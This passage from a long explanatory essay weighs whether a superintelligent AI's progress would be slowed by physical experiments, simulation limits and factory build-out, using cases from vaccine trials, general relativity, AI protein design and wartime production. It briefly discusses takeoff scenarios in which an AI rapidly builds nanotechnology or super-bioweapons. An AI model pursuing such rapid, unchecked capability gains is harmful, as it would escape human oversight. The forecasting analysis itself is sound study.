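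- Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals, tuned them to six target colours and then scaled up production 30-fold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*.
- At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers gave an older robot scientist called Eve a language model and automated reasoning. It now picks its own questions about brewer's yeast and judges the results, as Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports.

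Some of these laboratories run only one experiment at a time. In July 2026 an operator asked the AI agent in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) how many experiments it could run before 8:30 the next morning. Each experiment took 39 to 60 minutes, and the software needed another five or six minutes to choose the next one. The agent estimated that it had time for 11 to 13, but that eight to ten was more realistic because some measurements would fail. Choosing each experiment instantly would have left time for perhaps one more.

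A narrow task can speed up tenfold or more without much effect on the wider field. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) notes that AI now predicts materials far faster than anyone can make them, and that automated synthesis has not much changed the overall rate of discovery.

### The Human Genome Project

People who expect researchers to find ways around slow experiments often cite the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book. Planners expected the project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment.

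Sequencing the genome suited parallel work unusually well, because one stretch of DNA can be read without knowing the letters of another. Once good machines existed, laboratories could run more of them. If more than half the genome was sequenced in the last two years, the whole job would have taken less than four at that pace. The project took thirteen years because most of that time passed before the final methods and equipment were in use. The case supports Yudkowsky and Soares on how much can be gained from better instruments, but the large gain in throughput took only two years off the schedule. A faster mind would have to develop the instruments faster to finish much sooner.

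They expect a very fast reasoner to notice that it spends most of its time waiting, and to put its effort into shortening the wait. It might replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones, or run several tests in one sample and separate the results afterwards. Instead of ordering a series of drugs from a laboratory, it might order a single bacterium with genes for making them all. It could also take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true.

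Some of these methods are already standard practice, and they save rounds, but each has drawbacks. Running an unreliable test a hundred times cuts random error tenfold, but it doesn't reduce an error that all hundred runs share, such as the one from the A-Lab's X-ray software. A device that covers ten guesses about one question may be practical, but if there are three independent questions with ten possible answers each, it must cover a thousand combinations.

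### Tests that breadth cannot shorten

Testing many machines at once can replace testing one for a long time when failures happen at random, but not when they come with age. Suppose a pump has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. An engineer who runs a hundred pumps for 100 hours will see about one failure, the same as from running one pump for 10,000 hours. But if the seals wear out only after 5,000 hours, the engineer won't see a worn-out seal even by running a million pumps for 100 hours.

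Running more experiments at once would not speed up the answers to much of what engineers and doctors want to know. Testing whether a drug extends a mouse's life takes two to three years, because that is how long mice live. Using more mice makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Corrosion under a coat of paint, metal fatigue in an aircraft wing and a cancer that appears ten years after treatment also take time to develop. Growing a billion cells from one engineered human cell takes about 30 doublings, at roughly a day each. Some experiments also need a machine so large, such as a fusion reactor, that its builders make only one at a time and can apply what they learn from running it only to the next one.

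Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how these waits compare with design time. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled the vaccine's sequence two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, about eleven months after that. Pharma's Almanac (2020) gives the dates up to delivery, and Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) gives the date of the first injection.

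| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first clinical batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 7–24 February | 17 |
| Review and preparation for the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| Human trials and authorisation | 16 March–18 December | 277 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The design took only two days in large part because Moderna already used the same fatty shell, chemical building blocks and manufacturing process in its other vaccines.

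The trials were short by historical standards, partly because Moderna made them large and let them overlap. It started the final trial in July, before the earlier ones had ended, and recruited about 30,000 volunteers. The trial counted infections, which occur more or less at random, so a trial with 3,000 volunteers would have needed around ten times as long to record as many. More volunteers could not shorten the four weeks between the two injections or show whether protection would last two years. A bigger trial also makes it easier to find a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, but not one that takes five years to develop.

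Researchers have two partial remedies for tests that take too long. One is to make things age faster. Many chemical reactions speed up with heat in a predictable way, described by the Arrhenius equation. If a component ages at absolute temperature *T*₁ in use and *T*₂ in the test, the test runs faster by the factor

$$\exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

where *E* is the energy barrier of the reaction that causes the ageing and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For an electronic part that works at 25 °C, with a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 85 °C runs about 96 times faster, so six weeks in the oven correspond to 11 years. If the true barrier is 0.5 electronvolts, the same six weeks correspond to only three years. To know the barrier, somebody has to have watched the part age.

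Testing under extra heat or stress can also cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use, or miss ones that would. In the 1980s General Electric tested new refrigerator compressors under harsh conditions meant to simulate five years of use, and none failed. In customers' kitchens they began to fail after little more than a year, and the company replaced over a million. Fatigue tests on metal have a similar problem. A conventional machine that loads a sample 20 times a second needs 19 months to reach a billion cycles, while an ultrasonic one that loads it 20,000 times a second needs 14 hours. But the ultrasonic machine can heat the sample, and the test ends too soon for rust to affect the crack as it would in a bridge.

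The other remedy is a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, as tumour size can for survival. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when a trial finally counted deaths, 63 of about 750 patients on either of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of about 750 on placebo. A better reasoner might have been more suspicious of the surrogate, but establishing that the drugs were killing people took a trial that waited for deaths. Surrogates work best when a similar product has already been tested against the real outcome. Once large trials had related antibody levels to protection against COVID-19, regulators could judge updated vaccines largely by the antibodies, which appear within weeks.

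### The cost of breadth

Running tests in parallel takes more equipment. The 99 kilns cut the search for the cracking point from 20 weeks to three, but if the other 98 take more than 17 weeks to build, a manufacturer with only that question to answer would finish sooner with one kiln. Building the extra kilns saves time when there are many such questions, as there would be for an AI working on a whole industry.

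Laboratories on this scale are large and take time to set up. A shared facility at Carnegie Mellon University has 60,000 square feet of floor and over 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory*. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik said in 2023 that building a self-driving laboratory takes years, but that once it is turned on, "it's like a Ferrari" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Must Go Faster*). Forethought therefore suggests that some kinds of technology may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun to supply the physical infrastructure for experiments.

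Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables cost more than staff in automated laboratories like Ginkgo's. In the earlier record recipe, cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of a reaction. Supply also limited what could be tested. GPT-5 proposed several enzymes that might have made the mixture cheaper to run, but the team left most of them out because no company sold them.

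AI may shorten the time it takes to set up automated experiments. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that work out which controls and robot skills an experiment needs, practise them in simulation and then try them on real equipment. In one experiment, the agents coordinated 19 robotic stages to make tiny light-emitting crystals in 96 wells, which then spent eight hours at 60 °C. Such agents could automate an ordinary laboratory much sooner than specialist engineers can. But they rely on instruments the laboratory already has, and a laboratory that wants a hundred more incubators still has to wait for somebody to make them.

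## Can simulation and better reasoning replace physical experiments?

If an AI could work out an experiment's result without running it, it would not have to wait for a laboratory or build a bigger one. It might simulate the experiment, or notice that old measurements already contain the answer.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that better reasoning could go very far toward replacing physical experiments. In the story, stars begin to flicker once a second, and a humanity in which Einsteins are common spends years decoding the flickers, four million bits in all, as a picture from another universe. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists use them to work out that universe's laws. Its inhabitants think so slowly that, once the two sides can talk, humans need only three alien days to get their own machines built there. Yudkowsky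 argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued the opposite the same year in *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, or get from past nuclear experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day, because the necessary data don't exist yet. A simulation of a cell might run fast, but he says researchers would have to check it against real cells, which live at their normal speed.

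Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data, the answer to a yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. He considers this limit so generous that it hardly matters, but it can matter a lot in simple experiments. The manufacturer with one kiln and a million possible cracking temperatures needed 20 firings, whose yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or just over a million. If all the temperatures are equally likely, even a superintelligence could not reliably find the right one in fewer firings of that kind.

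It could do better in two ways. If it knew enough about ceramics to narrow the range to a thousand temperatures, it would need only ten firings, though somebody must have collected that knowledge earlier. It could also put a microphone in the kiln, raise the heat slowly and note when the piece cracks. One firing would then give the answer, if cracking depends only on temperature.

Yudkowsky also mentions that a bit carries no information about a quantity it doesn't depend on, which limits what can be learned from the falling apple. For an apple, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, and a webcam picture is only about a thousand pixels high. Three frames might be enough for someone to think of Einstein's theory, but they could not show that it was better than Newton's. Even the brilliant humans in the story have to revise their physics when the third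 picture arrives, and they learn much of what they need from the aliens' scientific papers, which draw on experiments the aliens had already waited for.

Kelly underrates what people can find in old papers. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that one group of papers described abnormally thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers. Another group of papers, which rarely cited the first, described how fish oil thins the blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment without running an experiment. Showing that it helped some patients required a trial, which was published three years later.

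### What Einstein already knew

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on experiments, by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists six ways to get by with fewer or faster tests. Most still involve a laboratory, but the first is to think until one sees that earlier observations already settle the matter. They return to Einstein, saying that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, until astronomers measured how the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. In their view, the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

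Einstein already had most of the evidence he needed for general relativity. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had shown that gravity accelerates different materials equally, to about one part in 20 million. Experiments on light and electricity had led Einstein to special relativity in 1905. Astronomers also knew that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. That angle is roughly the width of a coin seen from 100 metres away. Astronomers had found this small discrepancy using 150 years of observations, starting in the seventeenth century, so Einstein didn't have to wait for the data.

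A faster and less stubborn thinker than Einstein might have reached the right equations for general relativity in 1913, with no new data. That year, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an early version of the theory to calculate the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of the observed 43. Einstein kept that version for two more years. When he found the right equations in November 1915, they gave 43 almost at once.

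The eight years seem to be counted from 1911, when Einstein first predicted a figure for the bending of starlight. The final theory was tested after only three and a half years. The 1911 figure was half the correct value. Expeditions tried to test it at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but rain stopped one and the outbreak of war stopped another. A successful measurement would have shown Einstein that his theory was wrong, and might have sped up his thinking.

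An explanation can fit existing data well and still be false. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune the first night they looked. In 1859 he discovered an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and used the same reasoning to predict a planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was as clever the second time as the first, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out which prediction was right.

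Yudkowsky and Soares note that a civilisation with spacecraft could have tested general relativity in under a day by comparing clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. They also point out that satellite builders can prepare for either result. When the United States launched an early navigation satellite in 1977, some of the people involved doubted that its clock would need a correction for relativity, so engineers built in a device that could apply it on command. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, saw it gain time almost exactly as relativity predicted, and switched the device on, which avoided a second launch. But the test was quick only because they already had a rocket and a satellite.

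The supplement also contrasts software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails, while engineers plan a probe for years because they may get only one. So people do replace experiments with thought when experiments are expensive enough, but they also run experiments on the ground. Before launching the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA kept its mirrors and instruments in a giant refrigerated vacuum chamber for about 100 days.

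### What makes a simulation trustworthy

General relativity contains only two constants, the speed of light and the strength of gravity, and physicists had measured both long before Einstein. Few engineering problems are as simple. To replace a test with a simulation, engineers need the right equations, enough computing power to solve them, and measured values for the quantities in them. They must also have compared the simulation with reality in similar cases.

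The flow of air around a wing meets most of these conditions. Engineers have known the equations since the nineteenth century, but to solve them in full they would have to follow every small eddy. The amount of computation grows roughly as

$$\text{cost} \propto Re^3$$

where *Re*, the Reynolds number, rises with the size and speed of the wing. A wing ten times as large therefore needs about a thousand times as much computation. Designers of airliners avoid this by replacing the small eddies with simpler formulas that they have fitted to experiments. The results are good enough that Boeing, which had tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 around 1980, tested only 11 for the 787 some 25 years later. The formulas are less reliable when a wing is close to stalling and the flow breaks away from its surface.

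Boeing still had to build and test the 787. In 2009, a bending test damaged the joint between the wing and body at a load that the computer model had predicted the joint would bear. The repair delayed the first flight by about six months. Test pilots then flew the aircraft for more than a year and a half before regulators approved it.

Robots have gained more from simulation. In 2019, researchers in Zurich wanted to teach a four-legged robot to walk without wearing out the machine. They knew the equations for its rigid parts but not for its motors, gears and springs, so they recorded data from those parts for less than four minutes and trained a small neural network to imitate them. With that network in the simulation, the robot learned to walk in a few hours of computing instead of months of practice and falls, and the skill carried over to the real machine.

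When engineers can't measure a quantity well, they can vary it in simulation. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds, on the theory that a hand that could cope with all of them could probably cope with the real one. The simulations varied the friction, the size of the cube and even gravity. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand completed the hardest scrambles in only 20% of its attempts. Variation helps if the real world lies within the range that the engineers thought to include.

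The American nuclear weapons program goes furthest in replacing full tests. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have vouched for the arsenal every year using supercomputers, X-ray images of imploding metal and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. They can check their computer programs against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. To find out how plutonium ages, they made samples that decay much faster than normal, and in 2006 they concluded that the cores of most weapons should last at least 85 to 100 years.

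The further a design departs from the tested ones, the less the laboratories can learn about it from those old explosions. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed plans in 2007 for a new warhead that would enter service without a nuclear test. It concluded that the laboratories could not yet be sure of certifying it. An AI with far better programs might need fewer explosions to reach the same confidence. But a state that has never tested a weapon could not use the American test data without stealing it.

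### Cells, wear and dirt

Biologists often lack the equations a simulation needs. In 2012, a team at Stanford simulated the whole life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model combined 28 sub-models and more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. Simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the bacterium needs to divide. Faster computers can shorten that time, but they can't supply missing facts about the cell. In 2016, another team built a living cell with just 473 genes and did not know what 149 of them did.

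A superintelligence might deduce some of those functions from related genes or from the shapes of the proteins, but it would still need a way to tell good deductions from bad ones. When OpenAI presented its work with Ginkgo's laboratory, it said that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without experiments, but that progress in biology depends on them. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because the answer is hard both to find and to check. The team therefore chose a jellyfish protein that glows green, so the robots could quickly detect whether a recipe had worked.

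Wear is a different sort of problem because engineers have a simple equation for it. When one surface slides over another, the volume of material lost is approximately

$$V = K\,\frac{F\,L}{H}$$

where *F* is the force pressing them together, *L* is the sliding distance and *H* is the hardness of the softer surface. The difficulty is *K*, which ranges from about one in a hundred to less than one in a million depending on the materials, the lubricant and the dirt between them. Nobody can calculate it reliably from first principles, so engineers rub the two materials together and weigh what is left.

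Contamination can upset a process that has worked for years. Abbott Laboratories had been selling capsules of ritonavir, an HIV drug, for about two years when some batches stopped dissolving properly in 1998. The molecules had begun to pack into a more stable crystal that nobody had seen before. Traces of the new crystal were enough to make more of it, and soon Abbott could no longer make the old form reliably. It had to withdraw the capsules and reformulate the drug. Programs that predict crystal forms have improved a great deal since then and might now predict that such a crystal could form, but they would be less help in predicting when or in which factory it would first appear.

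Makers of computer chips face this uncertainty all the time. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a chip of one square centimetre, a density of 0.1 gives a yield of 90%, and a density of 1 gives 37%. The formula is easy, but a manufacturer learns *D* by making chips and finding out what went wrong. Intel's solution for new factories was a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which engineers reproduced a successful factory down to its pipework. They copied details that probably made no difference because they couldn't be sure which ones did. A company that could simulate yield well would have had no need for this.

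### Designing proteins

Kelly was arguing against a scenario in which an AI learns in a few hours to predict how proteins fold and then orders custom-made ones by email. By 2020, the program AlphaFold had become very good at this prediction after learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Asking an AI to design a protein that works is a good test of how far computation has replaced experiments.

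Designers often start with a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. A small binder is a chain of perhaps 80 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains, far too many for any laboratory to test. Early computer-aided projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods need only tens to hundreds, according to *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026).

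On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on designs by its general-purpose models bound to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised programs then supplied the amino acids and chose which candidates to test (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, 35 of which (10.9%) bound. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had achieved 19% in its original paper, on a partly different set of targets.

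The success rate varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) lists 18 binders for one target, eight, five and three for three others, and only one for the last. The models did far better when they started from something that already worked, just as warhead designers can predict more when they stay close to a tested design. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

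Shanehsazzadeh gave Anthropic's models more help and more targets. Claude received 16,000 words of instructions on how to run a design project, access to open-source design programs, and 24 or 48 hours. It delivered 30 designs per target without human help on any design decision. Of the 1,320 designs with readable results, 354 (27%) bound. Among the designs Claude had ranked first for their target, 49% bound. The study also allows a rough estimate of the benefit of extra computation. When the model Mythos Preview worked on 14 targets at once, it could spend about $3,600 of computing on each, and 26.7% of its designs bound. When it could spend up to $10,000 on a single target, 35.1% bound, although the sets of targets differed slightly.

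If a share *h* of designs bind, the chance that at least one of *n* designs will do so is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A laboratory that wants a 95% chance therefore needs the following numbers:

| Share of designs that bind | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 10.9% (GPT-6.2, new binders) | 26 |
| 27% (Claude, new binders) | 10 |
| 70% (GPT-6 models, rewritten loops) | 3 |

Cutting the number of tests from 30,000 to 26 lets a small company order all the designs in one batch. Cutting it from 26 to three saves money but hardly any time, since one batch is enough either way. To save the remaining time, a designer would have to be sure enough of the result to skip the test. Designers are getting closer to that for some easier classes of molecule. *Latent-X* (2025) reports that, for each target tested, more than 90% of its designs for small ring-shaped proteins bound.

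The table does not account for differences in difficulty between targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, found no binder for one target. Another target clumped together in the test, so 120 designs gave no usable result. Even the successful designs are only predicted to bind where Claude intended, because nobody determined the structure of any design attached to its target. A drug must also avoid binding to other molecules, stay stable, have the right effect and do no harm, and testing for these properties takes much longer than a binding test.

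### Getting it right the first time

Fields differ enormously in how quickly people can test an idea. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares a programmer's compiler, which returns detailed error messages within milliseconds, with paying a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory. Quinn complains that philosophers of science have no good measure of how hard it is to get feedback in different fields, which makes it difficult for people who disagree about AI to work out why they disagree.

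Quinn also distinguishes an AI that could get a technology such as nanotechnology right on the first attempt from one that could do so after much trial and error. The most alarming old scenarios, in which disaster follows within seconds or hours of the first very capable AI, require success on the first attempt. If each attempt takes a month and has a 2% chance of success, the AI will need about 50 months on average, compared with two months if the chance is 50%.

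A machine with many new parts is much less likely to work the first time. If it has 1,000 new parts, each 99% likely to work as designed, the machine will work about once in 23,000 attempts. For the machine to have a 90% chance of working, each part must be about 99.99% likely to work. Designers can improve these odds by adding spare parts, using existing parts, or testing all the new parts separately at the same time.

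The atomic bombs of 1945 show why some designs need a full test more than others. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another. Its designers had measured uranium's behaviour in many smaller experiments, and they were so confident in the design that they never tested a complete bomb before using it. The plutonium bomb depended on explosives crushing a metal ball evenly from all sides, and they insisted on a full test, which took place in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima. The same people reasoned about both designs, but the plutonium bomb could go wrong in many more ways.

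Nobody has worked out which kind of problem most of the technologies expected from superintelligence pose, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI may become but very little about how difficult it would be to build the interstellar probes, nanotechnology or super-bioweapons that are supposed to follow. Forecasts of economic growth don't show how difficult these technologies are to build, since an economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone learning whether a particular weapon is feasible.

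Epoch AI proposes that some people study the question. They would first choose a technology and define it precisely, for example a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward. Next they would state how many copies of the AI they assume there are, how fast and capable those copies are, and what machines they can control. Finally they would estimate how much time or what resources those AIs would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, Binder's study of solar power built by robots.

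Epoch AI argues that we can sometimes tell what a superintelligence could build, even if we can't predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if analysts find no way for expert-level AIs to build it, a superintelligence might still find one.

Epoch AI also offers some successes, while admitting that it picked them to make its point. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used what is now called the rocket equation to argue that rockets could reach space. A rocket's gain in speed is

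$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass of the rocket with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second, even ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, generous for the gunpowder rockets of the time, the fuelled rocket would have to weigh about 3,000 times as much as the empty one. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4 kilometres per second, bring the ratio down to six. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and pick a promising fuel without launching anything.

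The first rocket reached space 41 years later. A faster thinker could have cut much of that time, but the equation doesn't describe how burning fuel behaves inside an engine. When American engineers developed the main engine for the Moon rocket in the early 1960s, violent pressure waves kept destroying it. They set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the waves would die down, and tried one pattern of metal baffles after another. It took them about 2,000 full-scale firings to find one that worked.

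## How fast has industry been built in wars and crash programmes?

During the Second World War, American factories increased their annual output of warplanes from 921 in 1939 to 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output grew 105-fold in five years, doubling about every nine months on average. The industry employed 2.1 million people at its peak in late 1943, according to Rumerman's *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II*, and by spring 1944 it was making more planes than the armed forces could use.

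Tank production rose faster and levelled off sooner. WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production* gives 331 tanks and self-propelled guns for 1940, 4,052 for 1941, 24,997 for 1942 and 29,497 for 1943. Output grew twelvefold in 1941 and sixfold in 1942, but only 18% in 1943. The Army and the carmaker Chrysler agreed in August 1940 to build a tank plant near Detroit, and the first tanks came out the following April. Those eight months were the plant's *construction lag*, the time between committing resources to a plant or machine and its first useful output. The plant had delivered only 500 tanks by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to TACOM (2014), the Army's tank command, and the government then asked for 1,000 a month.

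Eighteen American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels that replaced those sunk by German submarines. The early ones took about 230 days from laying the keel to delivery, and the average later fell to about 42. In November 1942, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the Robert E. Peary less than five days after laying its keel. That record was partly a publicity exercise, and workers had assembled sections weighing up to 250 tons before the keel was laid. The 42-day average also leaves out the time other factories spent rolling the steel and building the engines.

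Ford had much more trouble with Willow Run, a bomber plant near Detroit. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, promised a B-24 bomber every hour. The plant assembled only 56 complete planes in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the plane, and each change meant altering the assembly line, as The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains. In April 1944, three years after construction began, the workers almost reached Sorensen's rate, finishing 453 bombers in 468 hours. Later that year the government cut its orders sharply because the war against Japan called for the newer B-29.

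Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about nine tenths of America's natural rubber. American output of synthetic rubber rose from roughly 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Chemists had worked out the main process before the war. The government paid for the plants and got rival companies to share their patents.

### Hanford and Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, had to build plants for processes that nobody had run on an industrial scale. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. The following summer the chemical company DuPont began building a 250-million-watt reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. It started up in September 1944, 21 months after Fermi's experiment.

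The B Reactor at Hanford lost power within hours of starting up, because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbed the neutrons it needed. The physicists' design called for about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers had insisted on 2,004 in case something went wrong. Loading the extra channels with uranium solved the problem, and the first plutonium left for the bomb laboratory in February 1945. The physicist John Wheeler had worried beforehand that a product of the reaction might absorb neutrons in this way. A better reasoner might have predicted the problem outright, but DuPont could fix it without a prediction because it had built a larger reactor than anyone could show was necessary.

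At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project backed rival methods of separating the rare form of uranium used in bombs. Workers broke ground for the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, in February 1943. Copper was scarce, so the builders borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. When operators tried to start the first large unit in November, the magnets short-circuited. The second unit ran in January 1944. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, pushed uranium gas through barriers with microscopic pores. Construction began before anyone could make a barrier good enough to use, and K-25 didn't contribute useful amounts of enriched uranium until 1945.

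### Factories, processors, drones and shells

Tesla's factory in Shanghai is the best-known recent case of fast building. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, counts eight months from groundbreaking in 2019 to the first trial cars. Press reports often gave 168 days, but those were working days, counted from receiving permits to finishing the plant. At five working days a week, that is about 34 weeks, or just under eight months, so the two figures cover nearly the same period. Neither includes the time it took to reach volume production. Ordinary customers received their first cars in January 2020, a year after groundbreaking, and Tesla had been making the same model in California since 2017.

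In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It held 100,000 Nvidia processors, and xAI says it took another 92 days to double that number. The company saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. It ran the turbines at first without air-quality permits, arguing that temporary turbines did not need any. The 122 days do not include making the processors, which came from chip factories that had taken years to build. Colossus therefore shows how quickly a buyer with enough money can assemble equipment that others already produce.

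Ukraine expanded its production of small attack drones without first building large factories. The pilot steers these first-person-view (FPV) drones using video from an onboard camera. According to Denain and Rivière, production began in small workshops and grew to more than two million drones a year. Assembling one takes little more than a bench, a soldering iron and hobby-market parts, many of which Chinese factories were already making in large numbers.

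Artillery shells are much simpler than drones, yet the United States and Europe were slow to make more of them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by late 2025, but had reached only about 40,000 by that summer. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and delivered about half on time. Explosives and propellant were in short supply, and manufacturers hesitated to build plants without long-term contracts. Neither the United States nor the European Union took over other industries, as the United States had in 1942, so these figures reflect peacetime urgency more than the fastest rate at which shells could be made.

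### Growth before and after a shock

To estimate how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after past surges in demand. A multiplier of 2 in their figures means output doubled in a year. The last two columns are calculated from theirs.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | After | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
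|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

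Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiplied industries' yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The fighters, both kinds of tank and the shells fall within that range, while rubber is above it and drones are below it. An industry whose output had been growing 1.3-fold a year would grow between 1.8-fold and 2.9-fold a year after such a shock, and its doubling time would fall from 32 months to between 8 and 14. For robots, they estimate doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged machines and 10 to 16 months for established types such as robotic arms, though a shortage of precision gears could slow some of this growth.

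The drone row's 32% annual growth is much too low for an industry that went from a few workshops to two million drones a year, so the row may cover a broader class of drones than its label suggests.

Dividing one multiplier by another is also a debatable way to apply these cases to a new industry, because it assumes that a shock speeds up a fast-growing industry in the same proportion as a stagnant one. Only American tank production was growing fast beforehand. If a shock instead brings almost any industry up to about the same pace, the last column is the better guide, and an industry that already doubles every ten months might hardly speed up. Denain and Rivière think it unclear whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Demand for a machine that can do most manual work could be far greater than demand for anything in the table, but wartime governments could also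 command whole industries, which a company cannot do.

These rates are for single products, which drew workers and materials away from other production. The American economy as a whole grew by about three quarters after inflation between 1940 and 1944, a doubling time of about five years. A country can therefore increase its output of one weapon much faster than it can expand its whole economy.

### Where the speed came from

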